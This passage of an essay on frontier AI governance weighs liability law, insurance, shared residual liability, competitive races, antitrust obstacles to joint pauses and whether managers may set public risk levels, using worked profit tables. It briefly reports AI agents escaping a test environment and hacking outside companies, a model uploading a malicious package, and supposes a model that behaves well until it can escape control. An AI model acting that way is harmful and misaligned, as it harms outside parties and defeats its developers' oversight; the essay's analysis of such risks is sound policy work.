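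The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage companies from investigating risks. A memo that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would be very damaging in court, and a manager who intends to release anyway may prefer that nobody write it. Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, citing research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability. Both effects are probably real, because whether records help a company in court depends on whether it acted on what it learned. Laws that require risk assessments are useful partly because they make it harder for companies to avoid learning about the risks.

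Legislatures can also take liability away. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a bill separate from SB 315. As introduced, it would shield developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, including harms caused by negligence.

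### The judgment-proof problem

Even if no legislature interferes, victims can prove everything, and the court orders the developer to pay the full $10 trillion, the developer cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

The next table assumes that the developer has $500 billion in assets and would certainly lose them all in a disaster. It compares the result with what would happen if the developer could pay for the damage in full.

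| | Release now | Delay for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected liability, limited to $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Profit after limited liability | $4.5 billion | $3.95 billion |
| Expected liability for the full $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Result after full liability | Loss of $5 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

With full liability, delaying the release is worth $8 billion more to the company than releasing now, which is exactly its advantage to society as a whole, but with limited liability, releasing now is worth $550 million more. The early release is negligent under the law, but the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't make it unprofitable.

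The table's assumptions tend to overstate how strongly liability discourages immediate release. If the victims had only an even chance of winning their case, expected liability would halve, and releasing now would pay $4.75 billion, compared with about $3.98 billion for delay. Managers may also care less than owners about the company's ruin, since they can lose their jobs and shares but keep the salaries they have already earned.

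Liability may not add to the incentives the company already had. If a disaster would destroy the company's value, a follower of Milton Friedman would already have counted the $450 million that delay saves the owners. A court that seizes the developer's assets after a catastrophe takes little from the owners if customers and investors would have abandoned the company anyway, so the threat of seizure does little to deter the release.

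Ben Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company with $500 billion could pay for the hurricane, but no company could pay for the pandemic. Liability therefore works fairly well for AI accidents on the scale of a hurricane and progressively worse above that. Friedman points out that when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, companies take too little care beforehand and victims receive too little compensation afterward. In the release case, victims would get 5 cents for every dollar they lost.

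Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps an American nuclear operator's liability for a radiation accident by reference to the insurance available to the industry. Victims should receive money quickly, but the cap does not make an accident any less dangerous. Inspectors can shut a reactor down, so the country does not depend on fear of lawsuits to keep nuclear operators careful. AI developers in the United States also have limited liability, but no comparable inspectors oversee them.

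### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Ben Friedman proposed shared residual liability while he was a law student at the University of Pennsylvania. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would set each company's share, and riskier companies would pay more. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims on one that fails.

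Suppose there are five developers with $500 billion each. Together they could pay $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the damage in the release case. The company deciding whether to release would still risk only its own $500 billion, so its calculation would not change. But its early release would raise by 9 in 10,000 the chance that its four competitors lose $2 trillion between them. That is an expected cost to them of $1.8 billion, which would give them good reason to object.

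As a group, the five developers would gain $2.25 billion from the delay and lose $1 billion. They might therefore agree on common safeguards, share tools for making models safer or require outside audits of one another. Ben Friedman expects them to form insurance pools, as large American law firms have done, and to charge careless members more. He also suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

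All this assumes the competitors can learn of the danger. In the release case, only the developer knows the figures, and it would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to the companies it is trying to beat. The formula could not fully make up for their ignorance, since it would rely on rough signs of risk, so a large company with excellent safeguards might owe more than a small reckless one.

Sharing the bill can also make a company less careful because others will pay part of it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Ben Friedman's main remedy is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money before anyone else pays. He worries that this could destroy a developer on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers having the others pay before the company goes bankrupt and treating their payments as loans. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, because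 the public bears the losses that a bankrupt developer cannot pay, and the public is much less able than competing developers to notice problems in a laboratory.

He acknowledges that his plan depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first company liable, there will rarely be anything left over for the others to share.

### When insurers act as regulators

An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. Insurers have written safety codes, audited their customers, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. They have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to hide information or comply superficially. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks when the good effects outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

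Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm where companies are already careless, for example because they could not pay the damages they would owe, are racing competitors or are overconfident. Whether insurers achieve this depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Trout considers insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that are not ordinary product failures. Customers punish a company whose product fails them, but market pressure does much less to protect other people.

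Frontier AI seems to fit, but Trout does not expect the market to produce the right insurance on its own. A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Trout therefore suggests that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own jointly, because a single insurer could not lose customers to a more lenient rival. Under this proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

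Insurance premiums alone would probably not change the decision in the release case. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $50 million for releasing now and $5 million after the delay. Waiting would save the developer $45 million on insurance but cost it $1 billion. For the savings to make delay worthwhile, the policy would have to cover more than about $1.1 trillion, and it is hard to see who could sell one.

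The insurer's power to refuse cover would be much more effective. The insurer would save an expected $45 million if the developer built the safeguards, and it would not share the cost of the delay. It could therefore decline to insure the model until the safeguards were ready. If the law also banned the release of uninsured models, the insurer could stop a release that no American regulator can now stop.

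This would give a private company a remarkable amount of public authority. The insurer would also protect itself before it protected the public. Its losses would be capped at $50 billion, so it would have no financial reason to treat a $10 trillion disaster as worse than a $50 billion one. An insurer jointly owned by developers might also be lenient with them. Trout's plan looks more useful as a supplement to a regulator, which could check the insurer's standards, than as a substitute for one.

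### Harms that leave nobody to sue

Liability of any kind works only if some victims survive, courts still function and the responsible company has assets left to take. These conditions might hold after the disaster in the release case but fail after a larger one. Expected liability would then fall as the disaster got worse, reaching zero if the company caused human extinction.

Voluntary standards would have no legal force after human extinction, because they matter only as evidence at a trial. Under shared residual liability, competitors would have no financial reason to prevent extinction, since they would never have to pay for it. An insurer could charge almost nothing to cover it, because no one would be left to collect. All three arrangements might still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent the largest. That is likely for some precautions, such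 as guarding a model against theft, but less likely for others. For example, a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control might cause no smaller disasters first.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer had risked a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the harm that might have happened. If one such release in ten caused a warning accident, the penalty would have to be $100 billion to match the $10 billion of expected harm from releasing now. The developer could pay that, but if only one release in a hundred caused a warning accident, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the company owns. And if the first accident were the catastrophe itself, courts would have had no chance to impose the penalty beforehand.

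## What one company can do while its competitors continue

In the release case, managers who delay give up money and may fall behind a competitor, because neither regulators nor courts yet make delay profitable. Executives in many industries argue that if their company doesn't take a risk, another will, and the public will be no safer. They are often right about the competitor, but managers can check at least some of the facts that determine whether the public would be safer.

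### The release case with two companies

Suppose two developers have each finished a model like the one in the release case. Each can release now or delay for safeguards, and its profit for the year depends on what the other does. The figures, again invented, replace the $5 billion and $4 billion that a company without a rival would earn.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | $4 billion each | Company $1 billion, rival $6 billion |
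| Company releases | Company $6 billion, rival $1 billion | $3 billion each |

If the rival delays, the company earns $6 billion by releasing and $4 billion by delaying. If the rival releases, the company earns $3 billion by releasing and $1 billion by delaying. Releasing pays $2 billion more either way, and the rival's managers face the same figures. Both companies therefore release and earn $3 billion each, although both would have preferred to delay and earn $4 billion each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI industry.

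Delaying costs the company $2 billion, but its rival earns $3 billion more as a result, whether or not the rival also delays. The two companies' combined profit therefore rises by $1 billion. This matters on a view like Heath's, which judges profit-seeking by its benefits to society, because the profit the careful manager gives up goes to her competitor.

The dilemma is also less severe if the companies face it every year. Suppose each company delays its release every year until the other releases early, and then releases early every year after that. Being the first to release early then earns a company an extra $2 billion in the first year but costs it $1 billion in every later year. Continuing to delay is more profitable if managers value a dollar next year at more than about 67 cents today. If a company could hide its early releases for two years, they would have to value it at more than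 about 82 cents.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more detailed version of this problem. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies race if the risk is low, self-interest alone can make them hold back if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Patience and faster safety research favor restraint. Secrecy about unreleased models discourages it, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

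But the risk to the companies themselves has to be high. In the release case, a developer worth $500 billion gives up $2 billion by waiting and saves an expected $450 million of its own value. That risk is too small to restrain a self-interested company, even though early release adds $9 billion of expected harm to the world.

### Added and replaced danger

The profit table leaves out harm to the public. If each release adds its own danger, one company's delay cuts the chance of disaster from its own model and leaves the rival's unchanged. But the rival's danger might grow if customers, including malicious ones, switch to it and it spends the extra income on releasing a more powerful model sooner. If the rival's expected harm rises by as much as the company's falls, the rival has replaced all the danger that the delay removed. The next table shows the total expected harm in each case, ignoring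 the tiny chance of two disasters.

| | Added danger | Replaced danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| One delays | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| Both delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |

If each company's product adds its own danger, one company's delay removes $9 billion of expected harm for $2 billion of lost profit. This holds even if its rival is reckless, just as a factory that stops dumping waste makes a river cleaner even if the factory upstream keeps dumping. If the rival's product would replace the danger that the delay removes, the company loses the same $2 billion and the public is no safer unless the rival delays too.

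Most real cases probably fall in between. The delay still prevents more harm than it costs the company unless the rival replaces more than seven-ninths (about 78 percent) of the danger. To justify not delaying, a manager therefore needs to show that most of the danger would reappear elsewhere, not just some of it.

A delay could even make the public less safe if the rival is more reckless. In the discussion below *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley supposes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. On those figures, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a company that leaves the race, and a company that delays one model is still competing. The argument also relies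 on the company's opinion of itself. Each developer may believe that it is more careful than its competitors, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, but they cannot all be right.

### How to tell which case holds

The kind of harm helps show what one company can prevent alone. When a model escapes control, the danger comes largely from how one company trained, tested and guarded it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 separately uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. More care at either company could have prevented its own incident, whatever the other did. These incidents look like added danger, but delaying a public release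 would not have been enough to prevent them, because both happened during testing.

Misuse is more often replaceable. A criminal who wants help writing malware can turn to any model that is good enough, so withholding one model achieves little if an equally capable and poorly guarded one is available. For both kinds of harm, managers could look for evidence on several points:

- whether the rival has a comparable model, and how soon it could release it;
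- where customers and suspected attackers went when a company restricted an earlier model;
- whether competitors sped up, slowed down or did nothing after earlier delays;
- whether the two models fail the same safety tests or different ones.

Amodei says that American developers' models are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If one company holds back a model, a rival might therefore release one that poses much of the same misuse danger within a few months. But software companies could use those months to fix the flaws that the first model would have exposed, so the delay may still reduce the damage.

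Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how rivals might respond. The model has three developers, each with its own share of the danger, competing for a commercial prize. Each accepts another month of delay only if waiting cuts the cumulative hazard, a running total of disaster risk, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how much finishing early improves a company's odds of winning it. With Gan's figures, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be r, or 0.25 percent, because no company could gain a lead and the group would take all of the danger into account.

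Gan assumes for illustration that racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent. As Gan concludes, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but a reduction of 18 percentage points would still be an enormous achievement for one company.

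However, the result is weak evidence that real danger is added, because Gan's model assumes that it is. On the same figures, the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals did not slow down at all. The finding about the rivals' reaction is more informative. When one company holds back a great deal, its rivals slow down somewhat, but Gan shows that they could speed up slightly if the prize were smaller.

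Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to replaced danger, since the risk depends only on whichever company is ahead. A company in second place doesn't directly reduce the risk by pausing. The leader can keep the risk down until its rival catches up, so the argument that a rival will take the risk anyway is least convincing when the leader makes it.

### Whether "someone else will do it" is an excuse

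Suppose the evidence shows that a rival would create all the danger a company avoided by holding back. A gun dealer might be just as sure that if he turns away a customer who has threatened to kill his wife, the shop across the street will sell the man a gun. Few people would excuse the dealer for making the sale, even if refusing would not have saved her. By selling the gun he takes part in the killing, and she has a complaint against him in particular. Managers' duty not to endanger others, which they owe to each person separately, seems to work the same way.

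The comparison is imperfect because most people who buy access to an AI model will use it harmlessly. Someone who judges actions only by their results may also see no point in a sacrifice that protects nobody. That is reasonable if competitors would fully replace what the company withholds, but managers will seldom know that they would, and the managers have $2 billion at stake.

Both companies can also use this excuse at once. Each claims that its release makes no difference because the other will release, and each prediction comes true partly because the other company reasons the same way. If the excuse worked for both, they could cause a disaster they could have prevented together, and neither would have done anything wrong.

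A manager who sincerely relies on the excuse should be willing to delay if her rival does. She should say so publicly, let outsiders check that she keeps her word, and support rules that would bind both companies. Heath sets a similar condition for excusing a company under competitive pressure. If she would release even if her rival waited, to earn $6 billion instead of $4 billion, then the rival's recklessness is not her reason for releasing.

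### Staying at the frontier to influence others

A more ambitious argument is that a careful company must keep up with its competitors in order to improve them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to attract staff. He says that when new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

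This is a plausible way to spread good habits, although the evidence is mainly the company's own account. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, presses both points, arguing that Anthropic's approach encourages competitors to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety. If a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to take risks to stay first.

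In the release case, an early release adds $9 billion of expected harm, and persuading the rival to build safeguards into one model removes the same amount. If the rival finishes a model every two months and would keep up the safeguards for a year, persuading it would remove $54 billion. By this rough estimate, the early release would reduce total expected harm only if it raised the chance of persuading the rival by more than about 17 percentage points.

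A company seems unlikely to teach its competitors to use safeguards by skipping its own. Amodei himself says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The Race to the Top argument may justify competing with models that have strong safeguards, but it gives little support to the early release.

### The 2026 letter and offers to slow down together

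Both companies in the release case prefer joint delay, so they have a reason to propose it. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. Felstead quotes its conditional offer, in which the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A company loses little by making an offer like this if the rival refuses, and the offer could move both companies from $3 billion to $4 billion if the rival accepts. Its weakness is that "we expect that we would" is not a commitment. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed end and somebody to settle disputes, none of which existed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon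 start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic could answer him most simply by publishing terms that a competitor could sign.

OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that no single company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is a good principle for the pace of a whole industry, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI should do with its own model before a government decides.

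The largest joint appeal came on July 28, when employees of several developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

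Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, while SpaceXAI was absent. The statement shows that many insiders, including senior ones, see themselves in something like a prisoner's dilemma, but not that their companies would accept a particular limit. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked for an actual six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Felstead notes that no developer paused.

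On September 3, the sponsors of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois then asked developers for more, calling on them to agree immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said that AI was likely to advance faster than government could act, that the companies had a "moral responsibility" to respond, and that a framework would not replace legislation. Five legislators cannot speak for three states, but a manager who leaves the problem to lawmakers is doing what some of the lawmakers most concerned with it have asked companies not to do.

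Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board committees. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. It could still reduce added danger by making each company more careful, but it doesn't change the temptation shown in the profit table.

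### Limits that a company can set alone

In November 2026, Anthropic went further and delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, mainly to align the model better and protect it from theft. Gangwar reports that it also moved over 100 employees to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

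The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is so far less than a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

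These measures probably reduce the danger from Anthropic's own models, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply reached the point in its normal cycle when it would refine existing models instead of training a new one. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks would still make roughly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the earlier pace.

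Delay may also hurt a company less than managers fear. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Many things move a new stock, so one day's trading proves little, but investors did not obviously punish the delay.

A company may also be able to reduce danger without delaying its models. For example, it could leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training, although hackers might then turn to a rival's model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In Gan's model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent on a less pessimistic assumption, while every new capability arrives on schedule. Customers lose the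 equivalent of about two months' use over the 18-month period. A real company might lose some of them to a competitor, along with money for future research. But managers often have options other than racing or stopping, and those who cannot accept a long delay should look for less disruptive ways to make their models safer.

### How antitrust law gets in the way

Joint restraint would do more than any of these measures, but antitrust law may bar American companies from agreeing to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause as one of these. A company that pauses alone runs little risk under Section 1 because it has made no agreement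 with its competitors.

The law makes an effective pause especially risky. Competitors can trust each other only if they make commitments, report breaches, allow inspections and accept consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these to prove an illegal agreement. Felstead considers it safer, though still risky, for each company to sign a separate contract with an auditor that decides when the company pauses.

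Safety may not be a defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic AI risk, since most of the potential victims are outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to test this when losing means paying triple damages.

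On September 18, 2026, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They rely largely on the events of September 12, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of support do not obviously amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). So even under the plaintiffs' position, a manager may delay her own model and lobby for a law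 that binds her rivals.

The plaintiffs' worry has some basis, because two companies that fix prices face the same pattern of profits as the two developers in the release case. Both gain by cooperating, and each is tempted to cheat. Antitrust law deliberately keeps such companies competing because competition benefits their customers. A joint delay would raise each developer's profit by $1 billion compared with joint release, so a court could reasonably ask whether safety was the real purpose. The delay differs from a cartel because it removes $18 billion of expected harm, which the profit figures don't include.

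Antitrust law is one of the background institutions that make profit-seeking acceptable. It stops companies from replacing competition with private government, on the assumption that public bodies will deal with the dangers competition creates. When those bodies act too late, the same law can prevent companies from dealing with the dangers together. Bores and colleagues asked for a joint agreement 15 days before the subscribers sued over an alleged one.

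Amodei had foreseen this problem and in September asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to enable them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also rejects a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion, and favors a narrow mechanism for safety.

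Federal guidance could help companies share test results or agree on common safety standards without discussing prices or release dates. It would be less useful for a joint delay, because it does not bind state attorneys general or stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing. Congress could largely remove the obstacle by ordering developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Some pending bills might allow such orders.

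## Whether managers may decide how much risk the public bears

Until Congress sets a level of danger at which developers must stop, each company's managers choose that level themselves. Critics object that nobody gave them this authority. A chief executive seems to be making a decision that belongs to voters when holding back a model because a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is too high, or releasing it because 1 in 10,000 is low enough.

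The objection is that managers have no democratic mandate, may not know enough to judge, and profit from deciding one way. These are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. For example, an elected minister has a mandate but may know little about AI, while a company's best safety researcher knows a great deal but is unelected and probably owns shares in the company.

### Mandate, knowledge and money

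In 2019, 181 chief executives of the largest American companies promised to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* (Bennett 2022) quotes *The Economist*'s reply that a few unrepresentative business leaders would gain "immense power to set goals for society". Milton Friedman had made much the same complaint when he wrote that executives who act as civil servants should have to win elections.

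Michael Bennett, a philosopher, accepts most of Heath's market failures approach but thinks it leaves managers far more discretion than it seems to. Some of this discretion comes from uncertainty about facts. An oil cartel's high prices are a market failure, but they also reduce how much oil is burned, so a producer cannot easily tell whether cutting its prices would leave the world better off. The rest comes from conflicts between people's interests that knowing more facts would not settle. If a soft drink company charges high prices, it helps customers who regret drinking so much and hurts those who don't, and it cannot decide which customers to favor on grounds of efficiency.

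Both kinds of discretion arise in the release case. More testing could narrow the managers' estimate of the chance of disaster, but it cannot settle how much danger people should accept in return for a useful model. An AI developer has no more expertise on that question than an ordinary member of the public.

The objection that managers have a financial stake applies even to a manager who is wise and well informed. A judge who stood to earn $1 billion from one verdict would have to step aside, however honest she was. When no regulator exists, the manager has no one to hand the decision to. But the direction of her financial interest is known, so outsiders should be more suspicious when she finds that a release is safe than when she finds that it isn't. They should also be suspicious of restraint when it is profitable, as when competitors agree to slow down together or a company proposes rules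 that would mainly burden its rivals.

### Whether holding back amounts to ruling others

Managers who delay their own model limit only what their company does. They are not governing the public, just as a farmer who decides not to spray a pesticide next to a school is not governing the school. People need no mandate to refrain from endangering others.

Releasing the model makes a decision for everyone. The public bears some chance of disaster whether the managers release now or delay, and voters don't make the choice in either case. A manager who says she has no right to set the public's level of risk therefore cannot conclude that she should release. If she lacks authority over other people's safety, that seems to be a reason to expose them to less danger.

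This reply convincingly defends the delay, but not the release that follows, when the managers still impose a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it. Somebody has judged that risk acceptable, and the objection that managers lack a mandate applies fully to that judgment.

Waiting can also hurt people. If the model would help doctors find treatments sooner, some patients may die during the delay. The developer's decision seriously affects these patients, even though the developer has not endangered them. The decision matters more if no other company can supply a similar model. An indefinite delay would therefore need more public justification than a delay of a few months.

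The reply fails when a company tries to restrain others. A developer that writes the safety rules for its whole industry, or persuades cloud suppliers to refuse a competitor's business, exercises power over other people, even if it does so for their safety. It needs either their agreement or some public authority.

### Where managers could look for guidance

Bennett wants managers to use democratic guidance where their ethical duties are unclear, not to become politicians themselves. He compares two sources of guidance, the spirit of existing laws and public debate among campaigners, journalists, researchers and ordinary citizens. A legislature reaches a definite decision, but it seldom addresses the particular question a company faces. Bennett warns managers not to treat a legislature's silence as approval, since legislators may welcome voluntary restraint but think that a law would backfire.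 Public debate goes into more detail about individual companies but never ends in a vote. He advises managers to follow political decisions where they can, but expects them to depend more on public debate.

Bennett's main example is a campaign over vaccine prices. In 2015 only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made a vaccine against the bacteria that often cause pneumonia, then the leading cause of death among children under five. The poorest countries could buy it at a reduced price. Jordan was too rich to qualify, but it couldn't afford to vaccinate every child there, including Syrian refugees. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for lower prices, and the companies eventually let humanitarian organizations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price. Bennett concedes that the companies gave in to pressure rather than seeking advice.

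The campaign could succeed because outsiders knew that the vaccine was expensive and the companies could lower the price at any time. In the release case, campaigners cannot object to a 1-in-1,000 chance that only the developer knows about, and the developer cannot correct its decision after a catastrophe. Under Bennett's method, managers must therefore publish their estimates early enough for people to respond, and must not corrupt the response. Bennett points out that fossil fuel and tobacco companies paid for fake grassroots groups, which helped create confusion that the companies could then cite as a lack of public agreement.

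Some business ethicists want public deliberation about AI to be more organized. They give three reasons why outsiders struggle to judge the technology: companies keep some information secret, laypeople cannot follow some of what companies publish, and some of a model's behavior puzzles even its developers. A single public meeting would do little about any of these problems, so the ethicists propose connected forums, some for experts and some for citizens, that continue deliberating as the technology changes. AI companies would have to take part because they hold much of the relevant information.

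This could work for general standards, but it would be too slow for individual models if a developer finishes one every two months. A citizens' panel could instead recommend in advance how high a chance of catastrophe is tolerable and what evidence a company must produce. Managers who accepted the panel's limit would have a much better answer to the complaint that they lack a mandate than managers who set their own limit. But they would still judge whether their own model met the limit, with $1 billion at stake.

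### Karpf's case against trusting a careful chief executive

Dave Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, makes the financial complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Dario Amodei's September call for AI companies to slow down. Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI but argues that Anthropic's commercial ambitions come first. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf contends that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

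Karpf is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those officials are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if people who have invested in Anthropic pay them similar salaries, they are hardly independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

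Anthropic has since begun the experiment. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October it gave METR's researchers access to its internal systems. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied solely on a report written by Anthropic, under an earlier agreement that let the company veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. With greater access, METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors.

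These results support Karpf's point about authority more than his point about honesty. METR reported the redactions openly, which a captured auditor might not have done, and Anthropic's reason for them is plausible. But readers must take much of the assessment on trust, and METR cannot order the company to change anything. A legal right of access would help, especially if evaluators could show the redacted evidence to a regulator.

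Karpf's argument is about who should set the pace for a whole industry, and it gives a manager no reason to release a dangerous model. If commercial pressure makes her judgment unreliable, she should leave a wider margin for error. There is also an alternative to trusting Amodei or waiting for a new law. Karpf cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could use its existing powers against AI companies much more aggressively.

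### Leaded gasoline and a pause that lasted a year

Companies in other industries have also held back before the law required it, with very different results. In the early 1920s, General Motors found that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Lead was already known to be poisonous, and experts warned about the additive in 1922, according to EBSCO's history. General Motors' medical committee urged great caution in a 1924 report, according to a chronology in The Nation. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant the same year, and New York's health board banned the fuel.

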